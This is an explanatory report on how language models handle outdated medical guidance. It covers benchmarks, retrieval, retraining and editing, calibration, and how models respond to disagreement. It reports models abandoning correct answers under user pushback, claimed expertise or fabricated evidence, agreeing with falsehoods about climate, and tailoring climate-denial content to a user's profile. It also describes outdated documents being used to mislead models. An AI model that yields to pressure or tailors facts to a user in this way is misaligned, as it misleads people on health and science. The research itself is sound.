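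To test whether models give outdated answers, researchers need questions whose accepted answer changed at a known time. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, took theirs from Cochrane, which updates many of its systematic reviews as new trials come in. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Their dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

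Most of the reviews had only one version. The other 4,379 covered 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed at least twice, and the verdict on 512 of those questions had changed. These 512 make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, which pairs each question's latest verdict with the most recent one that differed from it. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a sample of 100 verdicts from the full set and found that 92% were right. They also checked all 512 changed verdicts and corrected the errors.

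One of the 512 questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 Cochrane's reviewers wrote that large, properly randomised trials were still needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk for children who have already had an infection, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against the risk of resistant bacteria. The verdict became "supported", so a model that still answers "not enough information" counts as outdated.

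That may be unfair to the model, because a cautious reader could call the 2019 conclusion inconclusive without having seen the 2011 version. GPT-4o mini was told to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers' certainty was low, but the prompts for the tested models omitted this rule. The difference could affect many questions, because the most common change was from "not enough information" to another verdict.

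Vladika and colleagues tested eight models without search, all released between August 2023 and January 2025. The models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions, while a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would do so a third of the time. They did little or no better than chance on the latest verdicts. Their F1 scores, which combine how often a model's verdicts are right with how many of the correct ones it finds, ran from 26 to 35 out of 100, and random guessing would score about 33. The test shows that these models did not know the current answers, but it is weaker evidence that they had memorised the old ones.

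The full dataset gives clearer evidence that age matters. Averaged over five models, scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs, around 2023, are too late to explain this.

### Why older findings dominate

The developers of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, publish its training text. Vladika and colleagues searched that text for the title of every review in their dataset and found that mentions fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Older reviews have had more time to be mentioned in news stories, health websites and later papers. The counts cover only one model's training data and don't prove that repetition caused the wrong answers, but they fit the earlier finding that models favour whatever most of their data repeats.

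The models sometimes cited the outdated source in their answers. Asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral 24B cited a 2014 Cochrane review, which had strongly supported a change in practice. Cochrane's 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. The outdated answer is the more confident one in this case, so updating a model can mean making its answers less confident.

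### Newer models

TempoMed-Bench, a multiple-choice test published in May 2026, distinguishes outdated answers from other wrong ones. To build it, Guan, Jin and colleagues (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*) gathered successive versions of clinical guidelines, used language models to extract the differences, and turned these into 721 questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

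The table shows results for four of the 14 models. The last column counts only answers that gave either the current or the outdated recommendation.

| Model | Current | Outdated | "I don't know" | Outdated, as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% | 32% |

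GPT-4o gave the fewest outdated answers mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. GPT-5 rarely declined, and when it chose between the current and outdated recommendations, it picked the outdated one about one time in six.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A model may therefore be weak on guidance published a year or two before its cutoff, because little had been written about it by the time of the cutoff.

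The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate at recalling what earlier guidelines had recommended as they were at recalling current guidance. This matters to anyone judging whether a doctor followed the advice in force at the time. Guan and colleagues also asked models about pairs of old and new recommendations for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right point in fewer than 4% of cases, and most of its answers switched back and forth between years without any pattern.

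More recent models seem to hold fewer outdated answers. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, compared 12 models on medical advice that had reversed either years before or recently. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o both answered every question about the older reversals correctly, but on the recent ones Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% right and GPT-4o got 76%. The recent questions may be harder, since the two sets cover different topics. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of questions correctly without any documents.

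### When the model has the new guideline

A model can give an incomplete answer even when it is given the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, released in October 2026, builds on the guideline histories from TempoMed. They used GPT-5 to confirm which documents replaced which, extract each changed recommendation and check the result against the old and new texts. This left 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates.

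Each model can face a revision under three conditions:

- In the closed-book condition, it sees only the clinical topic.
- In the prior-only condition, it also sees the old recommendation and its year.
- In the full-evidence condition, it sees the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and has to write the updated recommendation.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, where the system doesn't have to find the right document. Each answer gets separate marks for recognising the revision, being clinically correct, and fully incorporating the revision. Suppose a guideline used to recommend drug A for all adults and now recommends drug B for adults over 60 with healthy kidneys. An answer that says drug B has replaced drug A recognises the revision, but it must also include the age and kidney requirements to incorporate it fully.

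| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models, but 22% of its answers left something out or got something wrong. Larger models in the same family scored higher on most measures, but the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it did not reliably shrink.

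Some gap is unavoidable because full incorporation is the stricter standard. If a recommendation has k parts and a model carries each one over with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability

qᵏ

With five parts and q = 0.95, that is 77%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The real data are consistent with this, since longer recommendations were much less likely to survive intact. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise answer, which encourages a model to drop qualifications. For a patient, it is more worrying that 8.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically incorrect even though it had the new evidence.

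### What goes missing

Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small model, in more detail. They found that 5.9% of its answers kept outdated advice, while 41.5% failed to incorporate the revision fully. Most failures were therefore omissions or inaccuracies in the new advice, which an evaluator who searched only for old recommendations would miss.

Qwen3-4B performed worst when new guidance replaced old guidance outright. It recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% when a guideline only removed a recommendation. This ranking is uncertain because the test included only 73 replacements and the variation across all 12 types of revision could be due to chance. The evidence is better that answers retain old advice when a guideline changes how strongly it recommends something. Outdated content remained in 10.7% of those answers,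 compared with 3.0% when the guideline added a new recommendation.

Telling Qwen3-4B that the new evidence takes priority cut the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the range of chance. This makes sense if the main problem is omission, because a model can prioritize the new guideline and still omit the kidney condition. A prompt that asked the model to list every condition before answering might work better, but the study didn't test one.

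GPT-5 did most of the grading and had also extracted and verified the revisions, so a mistake in how it interpreted a guideline could affect both the question and the grade. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded the Qwen3-4B answers and found nearly the same gap (31.4 points, against 32.3 with GPT-5), but it comes from the same company and may share some of GPT-5's biases.

As a more independent check, two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, marked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's marks. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision, 52.0% fully incorporated it and 79.3% were clinically correct. GPT-5 was slightly more generous, marking 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the revision. Of the 144 answers the doctors considered incomplete, they judged 61 clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra replacements and other selected types of revision, so its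 percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Most of the sample came from the main analysis of Qwen3-4B, so it isn't a human check of GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.9% either.

### Retrieving the right version

Retrieval is the most common remedy for outdated knowledge, and even a crude version helps. Vladika and colleagues took the first PubMed result for each MedChangeQA question and added its abstract to the prompt. The F1 scores of five models rose by 3.2 to 16.2 points, but the highest score was still only 42. The method did not check whether the abstract was recent or came from a good source.

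Results are far better when the retrieved document is current. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models an up-to-date document for each of 87 medical reversals, and every model then answered at least 86 correctly. The documents contained a short statement of the recommended approach, and an answer only had to match the current advice rather than the outdated advice. A model can pass that test and still omit half the conditions in a long guideline, so these results are compatible with ChronoEvo's.

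The same reliance on supplied documents causes errors when a document is outdated. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly without help, then supplied one genuine but outdated document with its year. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. Part of that increase comes from the models doing as they were told, so developers should avoid that instruction unless they control which documents the model sees.

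Newer models can also be misled by outdated documents. When given one, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right on its own. However, the test supplied only the old document. A search tool that also returned the current one would give the model a chance to notice the conflict.

Search tools often rank documents by how closely their wording matches the question, which can favour the wrong version. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether a drug approval is still valid. The approval document matches the question well, but the later recall notice uses different vocabulary and may not appear. When two versions differ only in a detail, such as a deadline that changed from 30 days to 60, their scores are almost identical. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses the deadline example, cites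 VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and scored 90% on a test of versioned documents, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

Developers can also add a document's age to the ranking. One common formula is

recency = e^(−age / h)

where h controls how fast the score falls. If h is five years, a new document scores 1, a five-year-old document 0.37 and a ten-year-old one 0.14. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a scientific search system that gives recency more weight for questions about current developments and less for foundational ones. Some versions of this ranking made the results much worse, which the developers attribute to poorly chosen weights.

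Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined relevance with date on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With this ranking, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move the outdated documents up the ranking. Vladika and colleagues recommend ranking by source quality as well, but no published test seems to have measured how much that adds on its own.

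### Stating when advice stopped applying

A date on a document helps less than one might expect, because it shows when someone wrote the advice but not whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals of advice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. With the dates alone, Llama 3.1 70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 7 of the 50 cases, and Qwen2.5-72B in 6. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Llama switched in 47 cases and Qwen in all 50. When a small table presented the same information, both models switched in all 50.

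This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, and it requires adding one line of text to each document. Smaller models gained much less. Somebody also has to know when the advice expired, and publishers seldom provide that date in a form software can read. A developer could start with documents that name the version they replace, then have a person check the ambiguous cases.

Asking a model to judge for itself whether a document is out of date is less reliable. In the same study, a Llama model labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

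### Further training on current guidance

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on cancer guidance from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. They first asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. Whenever it answered no, they recorded the answer it gave instead and an explanation of how that answer differed from the recommendation. Some of these answers may never have appeared in any guideline, so the training contrasts current guidance with the model's own mistakes, not strictly with old guidance.

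They then wrote the same material in four question formats. The most successful was the extended matching question, in which several short patient cases share one list of possible answers. The model must match each patient to a recommendation, so similar treatments appear side by side.

The table compares this training with two retrieval methods and two editing methods, which change the model's answers about particular facts. SEER-Bench contains 1,992 cases that ask for a cancer's stage under current rules. HealthBench Professional uses real conversations with clinicians to test whether the model's broader medical ability has suffered.

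| Version of Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging (SEER-Bench) | Clinician conversations (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Trained on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval) | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Training on matching questions improved cancer staging the most and was the only method in the table that didn't hurt the model's performance in clinician conversations. It brought a small model close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% on staging without extra training.

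The study doesn't show that contrast produced the gain. All four question formats included current and non-current answers, and the other three reached 61.5% to 62.7%. Training on any of the formats therefore added about four or five points, and the matching format added another two or three. Measuring the effect of contrast would require a fifth group trained only on the current guidance. The retrieval result also depends on the setup, since extra text easily worsens a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, and a large model with a good search tool would probably do better.

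Developers have to repeat training whenever guidance changes. Guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer go through four to six versions a year, according to Huang and colleagues. A developer could reasonably retrain once or twice a year and rely on retrieval in between.

### Editing or removing stored facts

Editing is meant to correct one outdated fact without the expense of retraining, but it works poorly on medical questions. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that edits typically took effect less than half the time, often failed to carry over to new situations and corrupted other facts the model had stored. Its own method, which supplies reasons along with the new fact, improved results by up to 11.3%.

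Medical facts are hard to edit partly because they depend on each other. A new blood pressure threshold changes who counts as a patient, which drugs they should take and how often a doctor should see them. *MedREK* (2025) points out that revised guidelines and retracted findings often affect several related facts at once, while most medical editing methods handle one fact at a time.

Removing information causes similar damage. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for making a model forget particular patients' records. Forgetting one patient eroded what the model knew about others with the same condition. A model would probably also struggle to forget one outdated recommendation about a drug without losing other knowledge of the drug, though patient records differ from guidelines.

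The old recommendation is also worth keeping, since a user may have read it or be taking a medicine that a doctor prescribed because of it. A model that no longer has the old advice can't explain what changed.

### Telling the user how old the evidence is

A model can also state the date of its evidence and let the user judge. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this when answering questions from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's guidelines, which the society revises on a rolling schedule. The system puts an "Updated guideline" badge on the relevant sources and adds a note to answers for clinicians when the guidelines document a change. A separate check looks for advice that a newer version has replaced, and must quote the newer passage before flagging anything.

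Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of these date features by switching them off. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers, the share of incorrect answers to patients' questions rose from 5.6% to 26.4%. But on questions that deliberately mentioned an outdated standard, the share of incorrect answers fell slightly, from 9.3% to 6.5%. With Llama 3.3 70B, switching the features off made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the type of question. The system also detects an update only if the guideline explicitly states it.

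These figures measure whether the answers were right. The study did not test whether users made better decisions after reading the notes. Stating the date is still worthwhile because it takes only a few words. For the question about children's infections, a model could write: "A 2019 Cochrane review found that long-term antibiotics may slightly reduce repeat infections but increase the risk of resistant bacteria." A parent or doctor reading this in December 2026 would know to ask whether anything has changed in seven years.

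### When the newest document is the wrong one

An AI system that always relies on the latest document will sometimes rely on a poor one. The latest document may be a weaker kind of evidence, such as a small trial published a year after a large systematic review. Even a new review can be a poor choice, like the vinegar review that included the trial that was soon retracted.

An official body can also change its text without new evidence, as the CDC did on vaccines and autism. A system that ranked the agency's pages from newest to oldest would have put the less reliable version first.

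The date on a file can also be misleading. Some systems sort documents by when they were added to the collection, so an old guideline that someone uploads again looks new. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting everything by recency can also push relevant documents down the list, and that a model told to prefer recent statements may still pick the wrong one.

The newest guidance may not be in force yet, or may not cover the case in question. A rule published in November may take effect in January. A guideline for adults doesn't replace an older one for children, and a US guideline doesn't replace a British one for a patient in London. If a user asks whether a doctor acted properly in 2018, the model should use the guideline that was in force then. TempoMed's models did worst on this kind of question.

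A newer document should normally replace an older one if it comes from the same body, covers the same patients, explicitly updates the earlier version, and was in force on the date the user is asking about. If it meets only some of these conditions, the model should compare the evidence behind the two documents and give the user both dates.

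## Setting confidence and deciding when to change an answer

A model that has found the current evidence still has to decide how confident to sound and whether to change its answer when a user objects. Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

### Calibration and the answer key

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

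P(the answer is correct | the stated confidence is p) = p

So 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To score a model, testers put its answers into groups with similar confidence. If group b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of group b − average confidence of group b|

A model can get a perfect score of zero without being accurate. If it guesses at random among three verdicts and always reports 33% confidence, its error is about zero.

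An answer counts as "correct" here if it matches an answer key, which somebody compiled from documents that stood on a particular date. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and matches the key on 80 of them, so its calibration error is zero. Reviewers then revise ten of the verdicts it had matched, and the tester updates the key. The same answers now score 70, and the calibration error is 0.10, although the model has not changed.

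Revisions on this scale are realistic, since a third of the questions that Cochrane had reviewed at least twice in the data behind MedChangeQA had changed verdict. Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. Annotators judged 92% of a sample from the same project's full dataset to be right. A model that knew every true answer would therefore match only about 92% of such a key, and it would look overconfident if it reported 99% confidence each time.

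The problem is worse when nobody updates the key. In the example, a model that had learned of all ten revisions would score 70 on the old key, while the outdated model would still score 80. A developer choosing by that test would pick the outdated model. Similarly, a model graded against a key written in September 2026 would lose points for answering that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

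A dated key would avoid this. Each entry would record the verdict, the document behind it, the date on which the verdict took effect and, if something has replaced it, the date on which it stopped applying. The tester could then score one set of answers twice, against the key as it stood at the model's training cutoff and against the key today. For a model that always states 80% confidence, the two scores would suggest different things:

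| Score at cutoff | Score today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Well calibrated on both dates |
| 80 | 70 | Well calibrated at the cutoff, outdated since |
| 70 | 80 | Using newer information, for example from search |
| 70 | 70 | Overconfident on both dates |

Real tests need far more than 100 questions, because chance alone can move a score of 80 by about eight points either way.

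A model can also allow for revisions it has no record of. Suppose it would otherwise report 80% confidence, but reviewers typically overturn one in eight of the verdicts that its answers match before anyone asks the question. It should then report 70%, which is 7/8 of 80%. Dated answer keys from earlier years would show how quickly verdicts change in each field, and so how much to lower the model's confidence.

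### Whether there is a consensus and whether it is right

A model can have high confidence that specialists agree on a claim and lower confidence that the claim is true. In September 2026, it could have been nearly certain that most complexity theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it should have been less confident in the hypothesis itself, because nobody had proved it. Similarly, in March 2020 it could have been nearly certain what the WHO's position on airborne transmission of COVID-19 was, but it should have been less confident that the position was correct.

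Let A be a claim and C the event that specialists agree on it. The two kinds of confidence combine as follows:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

If a model is 90% sure that a consensus exists, and gives the claim a 95% chance of being true if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't, its confidence in the claim should be (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.915, or about 92%. Readers can't tell from that figure how much of the doubt is about whether specialists agree and how much is about whether they are right. They can look for a guideline or a poll to check for agreement, but they may have to wait for another trial to find out whether the specialists are right.

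An answer can say in ordinary words both how far researchers agree and what the evidence suggests. Asked whether drinking vinegar helps people lose weight, a model could write: "Researchers have not settled how much weight people lose by drinking vinegar. A small loss looks more likely than none, but a 2025 review's estimate of about 7 kilograms draws partly on a trial that its journal has since retracted."

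Testers can score a model's statements about expert agreement separately from its confidence in the claims themselves. They can check the statements about agreement against current guidelines, reviews and polls. Its confidence in the claims takes longer to judge, because the best evidence is whether later work overturns them.

### Overstating what a study found

A careful confidence figure is little help if the model applies it to a broader claim without saying so. For example, a model can turn "Participants aged 12 to 25 lost weight over 12 weeks" into "vinegar causes weight loss", which has no limit on age or duration.

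Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden findings in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They then checked whether each summary did any of three things that the original had not:

- drop the numbers or limits on who the finding covered, as in "parental warmth is protective"
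- move a result from the past tense into the present
- turn a finding into a recommendation

The three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models overgeneralised least, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of full articles as in summaries that medical experts had written for doctors.

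Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad generalisation. With a simple prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, and telling the model to avoid inaccuracies raised that to 80. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero cut the odds of a broad generalisation by 76% compared with a typical setting of 0.7. People who use chatbots through a website usually can't change this setting.

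Some of these changes are harmless. Many readers would see no difference between "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, but more recent ones still drop qualifications. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did not fully carry over guideline changes in 22% of its ChronoEvo answers. A developer could ask the model to state who took part, for how long, and how large the effect was before it draws any conclusion, so that the confidence figure applies to a definite claim.

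### What should change an answer

The odds calculation for retracted trials also works for a user's objection. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." People object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so the reply is some evidence that the answer is wrong. If an objection is twice as likely when the answer is wrong, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The model should be a little less sure but give the same answer.

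When the user repeats the objection more firmly, the odds should hardly move again, because a person who is convinced will insist whether or not they are right. To make the answer more likely wrong than right, the model needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely if the answer is wrong. Several things can be that strong:

- a retraction or correction that affects the main evidence
- a newer review or guideline that replaces the one the model used
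- a mistake in the model's own work, such as reading kilograms as pounds
- a document or argument from the user, once the model has checked that the document exists and supports the point

A bare claim of expertise is weaker than any of these. A chatbot usually can't confirm that a user is a cardiologist, and a cardiologist who disagrees can normally give a reason. So the chatbot should ask what evidence the user has for disagreeing, then check it.

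### Models that don't take back their own mistakes

A model can also fail to correct a wrong answer when it has the knowledge to do so. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this on three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected the wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model where Clinton was born. They kept only the cases in which those separate answers showed that the model had the facts to recognise its mistake.

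Next, they put the wrong answer back into the original conversation and let the model continue writing, to see whether it would retract the answer unprompted.

| Model | Took back wrong answers (politicians and other professions) | Took back wrong answers (children of named parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 2% |

When the models did take an answer back, they were usually right to, with 77% to 99% of those answers being wrong.

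To find out why this was so rare, Yang and Jia used unrelated trivia questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is treating an answer as true. In the new test, the probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers a model would take back. The models seemed to treat their own wrong answers as correct while writing them, even though they could give the relevant fact when asked separately.

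The researchers then altered the models' internal activity directly. Pushing it towards "this is wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of all their answers, and pushing it the other way reduced the share almost to zero, which shows that the internal signal influences the behaviour. This intervention isn't a remedy, because it also makes the models take back correct answers. Further training worked better, mainly by making the signal more accurate.

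Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often stop to correct themselves as they work. The leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models and much larger than the ones tested, so these percentages don't apply to them. The experiment still supports an easy precaution for any model, which is to check the main facts of a drafted answer as fresh questions, without the draft in view. If the answer relies on a paper, one of those questions should be whether the journal has retracted it.

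### Deference to people described as experts

Models readily follow claims about what experts think. In Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions in each of three categories. The prompt said that one to nine friends, experts or other AI models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each type of group. The table shows how often the models agreed with a group of nine that was wrong.

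| Task | Nine experts | Nine AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of this agreement is not deference, since the models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong with no group mentioned and would sometimes have agreed with a wrong group anyway. Following nine unanimous experts is also sensible in ordinary life, and nobody had told the models that these experts were no better than a coin toss. The reading result is the most worrying because the prompt included the passage that contained the answer.

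Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured whether changing an answer does more good than harm. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. The researchers then asked each model to reconsider under three conditions: with no disagreement, after "another assistant" had given the opposite answer, and after an assistant "specialized in the domain" had done so. The disagreeing assistant gave no reasons.

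Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers that it corrects. On a yes-or-no question, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if

b / h > a / (1 − a)

A model that starts at 90% accuracy therefore improves only if it changes its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it changes its right ones. This is the same nine-to-one threshold as in the earlier calculation, because changing an answer helps only when whatever prompted the change is more than nine times as likely to occur with a wrong answer as with a right one.

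None of the five models met this standard when the supposed specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the unnamed assistant did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, changed its answers slightly less often when the assistant was labeled a specialist than when it was unnamed, and was more accurate in the end.

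Disagreement was more persuasive when it came with reasons, even bad ones. In a smaller test, both kinds of assistant gave the same two-sentence argument. GPT-4o mini initially got 91.8% of answers right. After the specialist's argument, it corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Because far more of its initial answers were right than wrong, its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

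Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points when a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the only model tested whose changes were selective enough to improve its score. These results come from only 250 questions.

Prompt wording can reduce the harm. When Tang and Lin added that the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. Across three models, harmful reversals fell from 171 to 76 when the models were instructed to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This instruction helped less when the specialist offered an argument, as a persistent user usually will.

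### Pressure from users

On 16 November 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. Researchers had tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, reports that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly.

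The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right. They began with simple disagreement, moved on to claims of expertise and finished with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

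About 80% of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement. The fall in accuracy implies that the models kept most of their right answers, so the figure doesn't mean that they gave up 80% of all their answers. It also doesn't show that fabricated evidence is less persuasive than plain disagreement, because the researchers used fabricated evidence after the models had already changed many of their less stable answers.

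A test that challenges only right answers would also give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind, even if the model ignored a user who pointed out a retraction. Testers should challenge wrong answers too and report both rates, as Tang and Lin did. They should also include users who supply a real notice or newer review, so that the test rewards models for checking.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, using user messages that ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 single replies, none of the models responded to scepticism by treating settled science as one view among several. On climate, Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strong sceptic as with a neutral user. Qwen became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral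 barely changed.

The two results are compatible. Cheon's sceptics expressed doubt in the same message as the question, while the UNESCO researchers disagreed with an answer the model had already given. Cheon also relied mainly on counts of certain kinds of wording, and a model can assert a consensus more strongly without being more accurate.

Cheon's longer conversations look more like the UNESCO results. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness hardly changed because it rebutted myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. On vaccines, its rebuttals of myths weakened slightly even in single replies. A test that uses one topic and one message per conversation would miss both problems.

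Probes of the models' internal activity distinguished neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral (guessing would give 50%). Mistral may have held its position because it barely detected the scepticism, though its answers did begin to shift over five turns. Cheon concludes that testers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is resisting pressure or failing to detect it.

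A user can affect the answer without arguing. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness in which chatbots' answers about climate varied with the information they had about the user. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, gave climate denial content to a test user who appeared to be anti-science. Developers whose chatbots retain past conversations should therefore test the same factual questions with different user histories and check that the facts stay the same.

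### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A user who doubts one chatbot may ask two more, and a developer may have several models discuss a question and report what they agree on. Neither method shows what experts think. Models often make the same mistakes, as Thelwall's three models did with retracted papers. Their agreement is even less informative if they have discussed the question first.

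Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, studied this with medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of one model, each playing a different specialist, analysed each question separately and voted. Each copy then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. The team repeated the experiment with three open-weight models.

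Even the first votes were far from independent. The three copies of Qwen3-32B, one of the models, agreed on the same wrong answer on 8.2% of questions. The model answers about 83% of the English questions correctly in a single attempt, so if the copies had made unrelated mistakes, all three would have been wrong on about 0.5% of questions (0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17).

After the discussion, the copies were unanimous on 97% of questions, up from 81%, but their unanimous answers were right only 84.5% of the time, down from 89.9%. The share of questions on which they were unanimously wrong rose to 15.0%.

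The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means that agreement is no better than chance at telling them apart. Across all three models and both languages, the AUROC fell from 62–69% before the discussion to 54–57% afterwards.

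When one copy disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer almost as often when it had been right (59% to 72% of cases) as when it had been wrong (63% to 78%). The unanimous final answers therefore mix those the copies agreed on from the start with those that began as a two-to-one split. On the English exam, the first group was right 81% to 94% of the time, and the second only 58% to 63%.

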